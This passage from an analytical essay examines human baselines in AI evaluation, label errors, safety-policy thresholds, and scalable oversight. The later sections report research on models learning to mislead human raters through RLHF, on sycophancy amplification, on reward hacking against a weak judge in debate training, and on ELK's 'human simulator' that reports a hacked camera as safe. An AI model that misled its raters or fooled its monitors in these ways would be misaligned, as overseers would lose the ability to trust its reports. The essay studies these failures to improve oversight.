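Software shows a similar pattern, with better measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR (November 2026) measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, and looks for the longest tasks a model can finish in half its attempts. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. Today's public models can finish tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer set with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually do at least as well as the skilled people it tested.

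Models do worse at work that is harder to check. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to keep their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

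### Three explanations for the order

Models might master some tasks first because people are weak at them, because the training data includes more relevant text, or because a computer can easily check the answers. The table compares these three explanations with the results. Its last two columns are rough judgments.

| Task | Are people weak at it? | Have models passed them? | Does text record who was right? | Can a computer check answers quickly? |
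|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience results | Yes | Yes, average experts | Often | Only for past studies |
| Diagnosis | In part | Yes, in small tests | Often | Only for past cases |
| Forecasting | Most are | Level with superforecasters | Often | Only after the event |
| Lie detection | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Essay grading | Untrained graders are | Not trained graders | Rarely | No |
| Mathematical proof | No | Yes, on some famous problems | Usually | Yes |
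| Software tasks | No | Often, skilled people | Usually | Yes |
| Open-ended research | No | No | Sometimes | No |

Human weakness alone is a poor predictor of these results. Models have passed people at some tasks people do poorly and some they do well, and have not passed them at others of both kinds. The table is a small, hand-picked sample, and the dates of the tests don't always show when models moved ahead. For example, every model Luo and colleagues tested beat the experts, so an earlier model may have beaten them first. Forecasting is the only task with a record of models passing one group of people after another.

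Whether the text records how things turned out matters more than how much text there is, as the prediction view implies. People have written a great deal about lying, so the amount of text isn't a good explanation by itself either. But a model still needs enough training text on the subject. Luo and colleagues improved a small model's BrainBench score by training it on 1.3 billion more tokens from neuroscience articles. When Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same 6,000 labelled pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 gained about 26 percentage points and the older GPT-3.5 gained fewer than nine. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from better reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field.

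Easy checking helps in two ways. During reinforcement learning, an automatic checker can grade millions of a model's answers and reward the correct ones without a person reading them. After training, a checker can pick out a rare good answer from many bad ones. Suppose an AI agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof. If 10,000 agents try independently, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and a proof checker will identify the valid proof. If 10,000 agents judged whether a witness was lying, many would be right too, but nobody would know which ones.

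Automatic checking seems to explain much of why models do better on proofs and software than on Epoch's research tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so a lack of automatic checks may slow progress without stopping it.

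On BrainBench, base models beat experts without any reinforcement learning, so checking can't explain their lead. It seems to come from the published results in their training text. Both checking and published results give a model information about what is correct, which it mostly lacks for spotting lies and marking essays. The weaker people are at a task, the less a model has to learn before it passes them. A model that was right 70% of the time would beat most people at spotting lies but lose to almost anyone with a calculator at arithmetic.

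### Separating imitation from reinforcement learning

Few studies include a base model. The chess models that learned only from human games passed weak players but not strong ones. In BrainBench, the most direct comparison outside games, further training lowered the scores. Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation interferes with its scientific predictions. Their scoring method may also have favoured base models. It relied on the probabilities that models assign to ordinary scientific text, which further training can distort without removing what the model has learned.

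Reinforcement learning on other tasks doesn't automatically make models better at predicting research outcomes. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did about as well as GPT-4.1 at choosing between AI research ideas, or only slightly better. Training on the outcomes of past comparisons between ideas helped far more.

In medicine, the same kind of training may have helped a lot with some tasks and only a little with others. In Brodeur and colleagues' five cases about what to do next for a patient, the median scores were 34% for doctors with ordinary reference materials, 42% for GPT-4 and 89% for o1-preview. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 already scored 92%, and o1-preview's 97% was not a significant improvement. Doctors with ordinary reference materials scored 74%.

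On this evidence, GPT-4 was about as good as doctors at deciding on treatment, and a model trained with much more reinforcement learning was far better than them. But the two models also differed in other ways, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 further on human ratings, so it was not a base model. None of the tests of language models on lies, grading or persuasion described here isolated a base model either. The models may therefore have failed to beat people at spotting lies because of a limit of imitation, or because further training made them worse at it, as it seems to have done on BrainBench.

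## What a human baseline tells an evaluator where people are weak

Evaluators use human performance in three ways, all of which work less well where people are poor at the task. It can be a point of comparison for a model's score, as when neuroscientists' 63% on BrainBench makes the models' 81% look impressive. It can supply the answers that a test counts as correct. And it can set a threshold in a company's safety rules, so that a model that matches an expert needs stronger safeguards.

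### A low bar that moves

Suppose a model can tell lies from truths 60% of the time. People manage about 54%, so its developer could fairly call it superhuman. If the model is equally accurate on lies and truths, and someone uses it to screen 1,000 statements, 50 of them lies, it will flag 30 of the lies but also 380 true statements. About 93% of the statements it flags will be true.

Beating a low human baseline is also poor evidence that a model is dangerous. Human experts averaged 0.221 on the virology test that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5. A model could double that score and still miss more than half the marks, so beating the experts doesn't establish that it could guide someone through difficult laboratory work.

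Whether a model beats people can also depend on which human score the evaluator picks. In the earlier two-domain example, a model with a mean squared error of 250 would beat the typical person in both domains. But it would beat the averaged panel only in domain B, where most of the human error was shared bias. In domain A, where most of the human error was noise, just three people could beat the model by averaging their answers, if their errors were independent.

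The choice between a single person and a panel as the baseline therefore matters most where people's errors come from noise. Where people share a bias, a panel does little better than one person, and only a different group, such as people with more practice or feedback, can set a much higher baseline. On Towler and colleagues' face-matching test, for example, a program that scored 85% would beat novices but lose to trained examiners.

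The same people can also do better or worse depending on how an evaluator tests them. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 153 people to questions about images, taken from ten existing tests of AI vision. They varied how long people saw each image (80 milliseconds or as long as they liked) and whether people read the question before or after seeing it.

One study tested online participants and 20 models on 960 two-choice questions about images. People were right 66.9% of the time when they glimpsed the image and then read the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and took their time. Thirteen of the models scored above 66.9%, but only six scored above 81.0%. On one of the study's ten tests, the viewing conditions changed people's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

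Even the higher score isn't the limit of human ability. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong under the best conditions. For the stronger models, about three-quarters of these questions came from three tests that often depend on small details in large images. Kang and colleagues suspect that people couldn't make out some of the details on a fixed-size screen. If so, part of the apparent human weakness came from how the study displayed the images.

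Earlier "superhuman" results had similar problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. But the systems answered every question, while on six of the tasks people answered only 100, which for one task was 3% of the total. On another task, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, so they may have had little incentive to answer carefully.

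The human scores weren't comparable with each other either. Most came from a majority vote of several people, but the score on a task about word meanings was an average of individual scores. So the same row of the leaderboard mixed Cunningham's medium sense of beating people with his weak one. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the results weren't real evidence of superhuman ability, but also didn't establish that people were still better.

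### When people's answers count as the truth

Many tests score answers against labels that people supplied, and some of those labels are wrong. Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions and 90% of its labels are right. One model is right 96% of the time, and its errors are independent of the labellers' errors. It agrees with the label when both are right (0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864) and when both are wrong (0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004), so it scores 86.8%. A second model that reproduces the labels exactly scores 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time.

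In general, a model that is right with probability *a* on a test whose labels are right with probability *q* scores

s = a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q)

if the two sets of errors are independent. The table applies this formula to labels of different quality. "Another person" is someone who is exactly as accurate as the labellers and makes independent errors.

| Share of labels that are right | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 96% of the time | Score of another person | Score of an exact copy of the labels |
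|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 82.0% | 100% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 68.4% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 54% | 54.0% | 53.7% | 50.3% | 100% |

The bottom row uses people's accuracy at detecting lies. If an evaluator used people's judgments about lies as labels, a perfect lie detector would score only about four points higher than another person, and both would seem close to guessing.

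Errors in the labels also distort the human baseline. Declerck and colleagues report that, for one well-known reading test, researchers treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the truth. This measures agreement among people rather than their accuracy. If the labels are 90% right, a model that reproduces them exactly would seem to beat people by 18 points while being no more accurate than they are.

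How much this favours imitators depends on the kind of error. No model can predict random slips, so a model does best against them by answering correctly. But if the labellers share a bias, a model can learn it from human text and gain points by repeating it. In this example, a model can expect to score well above 90% only if it makes some of the same errors as the labellers, so such a score would be a warning sign. A majority vote among several labellers would remove many of the random slips but not the shared bias.

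SuperGLUE's answer key contained errors that a careful person could not have predicted. In one reading question about what changes an object's motion, the key marked "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A system trained on questions from the same source might learn some of its quirks, as Declerck and colleagues point out, but a person taking the test can't.

### Human comparisons in safety rules

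Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Several of its thresholds compare a model with people. The table simplifies the version that took effect in July 2026.

| Capability | Threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps someone make or obtain such a weapon and use it | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
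| Developing new chemical or biological weapons | The model replaces expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | A few hundred leading specialists |
| Automating AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | The company's own staff |
| Speeding up AI research | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The rate of progress without much help from AI |

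These thresholds avoid one kind of false alarm because none of them is a test score. If experts do badly on a virology exam, a model could beat them on it and trigger a rule based on that exam too early. Anthropic's rule for new weapons instead depends on whether a team using the model could do everything from design to deployment. But somebody has to judge that, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

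From March 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed this threshold, but wrote that ruling out the ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month, it rewrote the whole policy that set the threshold.

METR, an outside reviewer, drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it questioned whether Anthropic had noticed.

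Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for doubling the speed of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document from the day before the filing stated that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But they suggest that a company may be unable to tell from its current models when it has reached such a threshold.

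The baseline is part of the problem. The policy compares today's rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much. Once AI does a lot of the research, nobody can measure the human rate anymore, so the comparison relies on old records and a judgment about how fast research would have gone without AI.

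OpenAI defines its highest cybersecurity threshold mostly by what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The threshold would work equally well if people were bad at finding flaws.

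In August, however, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains this threshold. In December, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from the news site ai-today.org. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

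For this, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for predicting text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is convenient because developers can calculate it without human judges. But even small, old models beat unpractised people on it, so how far a system scores above human level would be weak evidence of whether people could still control it.

A threshold set at human level can also come too late, because it doesn't account for cost and scale. For example, the AI agent that identified Hacker News users was cheap enough to run on thousands of people at once, so it could threaten privacy without surpassing any expert. Anthropic's rule about replacing its researchers does include cost, but only to exclude models that would be much more expensive than people.

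### How well developers document their baselines

An evaluator who reads that a model "beats experts" needs to know which experts and under what conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They developed its 28 criteria with advice from 23 specialists in government, universities, AI companies and other organisations.

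Under the STREAM standard, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also report the participants' scores with a measure of uncertainty, any differences between their test and the model's, how much time they had, what tools they could use and what motivated them to do well. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score. STREAM covers only how well developers report a test, so a thorough report on a badly designed test could still meet the standard.

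McCaslin and colleagues rely heavily on a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues about rigour in human baselines. They cite it for several common problems, including vague claims that a model is "above human average", shortened tests for people, and samples that are too small. They add that a poorly motivated or badly equipped group will score too low, which can make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

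Sample size matters a great deal when people's scores vary widely. Suppose experts' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for their average extends about 19 points in each direction with a sample of five experts, and about six with a sample of 30. If five experts average 50%, an evaluator can't tell from the data whether a model that scores 60% is better or worse than experts in general.

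In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti later applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight were fully met. None of the reports met the other seven, which included explaining what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

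The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better but not whether that was cause for concern. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level with them on the other three.

Reed and colleagues note a flaw even in this comparison. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini only had to pick a single answer. The format can change the result considerably. o3's improvement over the older o1 appeared only on the harder version, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both scored 59% on the easier version.

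Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. Kang and colleagues did a larger and more recent audit, though it covers image tests rather than safety reports. They reviewed the papers behind 101 tests in a widely used collection, as of January 2026. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't state how many people took part. One paper mentioned a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

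Missing details make surprising results hard to explain, though they don't mean that the original studies were careless. The published human accuracy on a test of finding details in images was 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% on a sample of the same questions, even under the best conditions. The participants also had an easier answer format, with two options instead of the original set. Depending on which score an evaluator uses, people appear either nearly perfect at this task or not much better than chance.

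### Getting more out of human scores

McCaslin and colleagues make a good case for keeping human baselines despite these problems. A score of 60% means little by itself, and comparing models only with each other can have what they call a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks only slightly better than the last while the absolute level becomes dangerous. Human performance is a steadier comparison because it usually changes more slowly than that of the latest models.

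A low human baseline can also be useful when a model scores below it. In one of the standard's sample texts, a developer tests whether a model can solve laboratory problems, and science graduates without specialist training score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, while a higher score only means more testing is needed. This works as long as people who score at that level aren't dangerous themselves.

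Sometimes the right comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work, even if they do it badly. For example, a school that can't afford trained graders needs to know whether a model would mark essays better than untrained graders would, not how close it would come to perfection.

The most direct fix is to replace human labels with real outcomes, as forecasting tests do. Where outcomes don't exist, evaluators can have specialists recheck the questions where a model's answer differs from the label. In the earlier example, the answers of the model that is right 96% of the time would differ from the labels on 132 of 1,000 questions. The model would be right on 96 of these and the label on 36, so rechecking all 132 would find 96 of the 100 wrong labels.

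Checking only the questions on which the model and the labels disagree wouldn't expose a model that copies the labellers, because it never disagrees with them. Evaluators would also need to check a random sample of the questions on which the model and the labels agree. About one in ten of the copied answers would be wrong, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly contain at least one error.

Testing several groups would make it harder to pick a convenient comparison. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers and some information about the participants. Anyone could then calculate the scores of the typical person, the best person and a panel. The results would also indicate why people are weak at the task, since a panel that does much better than its members suggests that noise is a cause of their errors.

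Evaluators should also test people and models under matching conditions. Kang and colleagues recommend giving both the same questions, options and scoring, and letting people read the question first and take their time. For questions about fine detail, they suggest allowing people to zoom in, or stating that the display limited the human score.

Evaluators can also use absolute scales, such as where a score falls between guessing and the best achievable result, or how often a tool's warnings are false. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a group of experts what level would be dangerous, for example through a Delphi process, in which the experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's views. But estimating what an unfamiliar technology would let people do is itself a task with little feedback, so the experts' agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

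Human baselines also go out of date, as the superforecasters' 2024 predictions on ForecastBench did, and new panels are becoming harder to assemble because people increasingly use AI in their work. An evaluator can forbid AI during the test, but people who normally rely on it may do worse than their predecessors did. Anthropic keeps the standard fixed in its rule about new weapons by asking whom a team would have to recruit if it had only the best AI models of 2023. But evaluators can no longer recruit people who have worked only with those models.

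## Human judges where human judgment is the weak point

People's judgments also help train AI systems, so a bias that raters share can become part of the model. This can do more lasting damage than a bad human baseline, which makes a test result misleading.

### How approval becomes a reward

People can't rate every answer a model gives during reinforcement learning, so developers collect a limited number of ratings, often by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The reward model therefore imitates human judges, averaging out their random disagreements but keeping the errors they share.

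Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when raters tend to favour agreement. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear.) In the simplest case, a user's question assumes something false, and the model either goes along with it or corrects it. If a share *q* of raters prefer the answer that goes along with it, training changes the odds of that answer to

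new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)]^β

where β is how strongly training pursues the reward instead of keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the model originally goes along with the false belief 30% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer that. After training, it will do so 39% of the time if β is 1, 76% if β is 5 and 96% if β is 10. A mild preference among raters can thus become a near-certainty in the model, much as low-temperature sampling strengthens whichever answer is most common.

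The same formula gives some reason for optimism when raters' errors are random rather than shared. Suppose raters pick the right answer 54% of the time on every question. A model that starts at 50% would then reach 83% at β = 10, well above its raters. But if the raters all get the same 54% of questions right, a model that learns their preferences perfectly will be right only 54% of the time.

Real raters seem to favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

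People also tend to prefer long answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer of two answers won 72% of 999 votes. Some of that preference was probably reasonable, since the lowest-rated models often gave very short answers.

### Raters misled by trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether this kind of training teaches models to mislead people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

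Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

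| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

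The models' answers became more popular with raters but hardly more accurate. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

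Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with the training. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't seen the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they used full passages, a newer model and written reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

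This reanalysis has gaps too. Chandna and his co-authors repeated only one of the three versions and did not rerun the human study. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the original problem did not return, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. The original researchers defended the limited information as realistic because people often can't check a long source either.

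The corrected run suggests that training on approval can teach a model to be right when the judge has the evidence and can use it. Where human judgment is weak, people may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell who is right, much like the reward model that never saw the passages. Models could plausibly then learn to mislead people, but this experiment is weaker evidence for that than it appears from its numbers.

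Newer evidence concerns what people approve of, rather than how training on their approval changes a model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then challenged its answers to TruthfulQA questions. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% without special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user.

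In the same study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one version of the model, and 198 others got feedback on their emails from one version. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the two versions told to be agreeable scored no better than the one without special instructions. Neither task had answers that were simply right or wrong, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its accuracy.

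### Reporting what a person would conclude

A model might also learn to answer as a person would, even when it has better information. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, calls this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a room. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what will happen in the room and what a camera there will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions.

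The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred. It could instead become a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera to show it still in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it's safe. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish them.

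The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main approaches and gives a counterexample to each. In one approach, developers would reward a reporter whose answers depend more on the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whether or not the camera is hacked. But the simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among all the situations that fit the picture.

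Another proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the situation has changed only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster in each attempt, until the movement fits between two frames. The human simulator's answer suddenly flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays the same. But it is hard to measure how much the situation has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely alters its state, even though the situation it describes is very different.

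These counterexamples only have to be conceivable, so they show that the proposals could fail, not that they usually would. The Center expects that, in practice, at least one kind of system would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

The problem is worse in domains where people judge poorly. The Center's example assumes that people's training answers are correct. Where their labels are often wrong, as in lie detection, a human simulator matches the labels better than a direct translator does, so training favours the simulator.

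A mild version of this has already appeared in chess, where Maia-2 copied beginners' blunders that it had the information to avoid. Researchers could correct this because they knew the best moves, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for many of the questions that people answer unreliably.

### When people can still judge

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce, such as the persuasive slogans in Cunningham's example of tacit knowledge. Few people could find the prime factors of 8633 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can check that 89 × 97 equals 8633. When checking is this much easier than doing, people can still supervise a model that is far better than they are at the task.

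This helps less in domains where people are weak at recognition itself. Spotting a lie, matching two faces and noticing an error in a paper are all forms of checking, so human judges have no easier checking task to fall back on.

People and models also tend to fail at different things. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of question, so people did relatively well where models did badly. The paper used questions designed to make models fail, which probably exaggerates the difference. Still, people may be useful judges of many answers that models get wrong.

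Where people can't judge well, real outcomes or formal proofs can sometimes replace human judgment, but both have limits. A model can get the right answer by a method that avoids the skill a test is meant to measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of bisection, which finds a solution by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. Every step may be correct even though the model has done none of the analysis being tested. The AI judges in that study tended to miss such shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

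Another option is to plant known errors and count how many are found. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI reviewing systems on them. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and the 11 systems together found 93. The medical reviewers in Schroter's study found about 29% of the errors planted in the paper they reviewed, though the papers and errors differed between the two studies.

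All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that it was missing. The best system also made about 51 comments per paper, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments unrelated to planted errors were valid. Planted errors measure what a reviewer misses, but someone still has to judge which of its other comments are false alarms.

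The same method works on people. An organisation could mix cases with known answers into its raters' ordinary work and rely more on the raters who judge those cases well. Researchers can also create test cases for lie detection by asking people to lie, but a rater who is good at spotting staged lies may be worse at spotting a model's.

### AI critics in peer review

Of the areas where human judgment is weak, peer review is the one where researchers have tested AI critics most thoroughly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the three criteria combined, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

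The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. They were told to make at most five points per paper, whereas people made about nine on average, so part of the AI reviewers' advantage may come from leaving out minor points.

In *PRISM* (2026), reviews by one AI system found 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, while human reviews found 31%. At least 4% of the flaws that system reported were invented, and for another system the figure was at least 16%.

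People miss errors in papers partly because their attention lapses. AI critics help by pointing out possible errors, which take much less attention to confirm than to find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found that AI reviewers listed more technical problems while people focused on broader concerns, so the two complement each other.

AI critics could also replace noise with shared bias. In a very small test, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI critique of a paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them see the paper more clearly or just drawn their attention to the same points, and their closer agreement doesn't show which.

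Using several AI critics only partly solves the problem. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issues 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better.

If *n* judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging them removes only as much noise as averaging n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges. With a correlation of 0.42, six judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2.4. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) similarly found that going from one vote to five raised one small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

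*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that pairing leading models with weaker, openly available ones lowered the correlation between the models' errors to 0.07. But the more independent panel wasn't always more accurate, because the weaker models made more mistakes.

### Debate and weaker supervisors

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides which answer is right. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument will recognise it once the other side points it out.

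*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. In the main experiment, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single AI, which might be arguing for either side, made no significant difference.

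This is encouraging, because many of the judges began with false beliefs that averaging their answers could not have removed. But guessing would score 50%, so the judges were still unreliable after the debate. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, reached 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on five pairs of stronger and weaker models. A critic improved the weaker model's judgments in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further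 rounds of argument after the first critique made no difference.

The format may also matter. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that having the two advisers work through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.

Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an automatic checker supplied the reward.

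The critic needed limits too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

Elasky and Kenton tested their methods on programming, logic puzzles and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Researchers need that check to measure whether a method works, but developers who have it don't need a weak judge. None of these debate experiments covered lie detection, forecasting or essay grading. Debate may help less with spotting lies, because a liar's words and behaviour give a critic only weak evidence to point to.

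### Looking inside the model

Overseers might rely less on a model's answers if they could read its internal workings, which is the aim of interpretability research. But Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, has suggested that this may become harder as models improve. In his view, weak models have confused concepts, models near human level have clear concepts that people recognise, and superhuman models have concepts that people lack. Shlegeris and colleagues cited this argument when they reported that even small language models predict text better than people. If text prediction is the relevant task, language models years ago passed the level at which Olah's argument implies they are easiest to interpret.

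One objection is that a model can be superhuman at predicting the next token and still write worse than people, so token prediction may be the wrong measure of human level. The argument also began as a sketch of a possible trend, not a measurement. Maia-2 is slight evidence against a simple version of the argument. The model probably predicts people's chess moves better than most people could, yet researchers could still read familiar chess concepts from its internal state.

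Wen and colleagues tested their trained models with a related method, a probe that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal state. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to write it on cue, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. This result doesn't support Olah's argument, because these models were small and far from superhuman. They may not have known that their answers were wrong, in which case there was no deception to detect.

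The argument may still apply to some domains where human judgment is weak. People have names for the ideas that matter in chess, but if a model found a reliable sign of lying that nobody had noticed, researchers would have no existing concept to look for.

### Where oversight loses a judge

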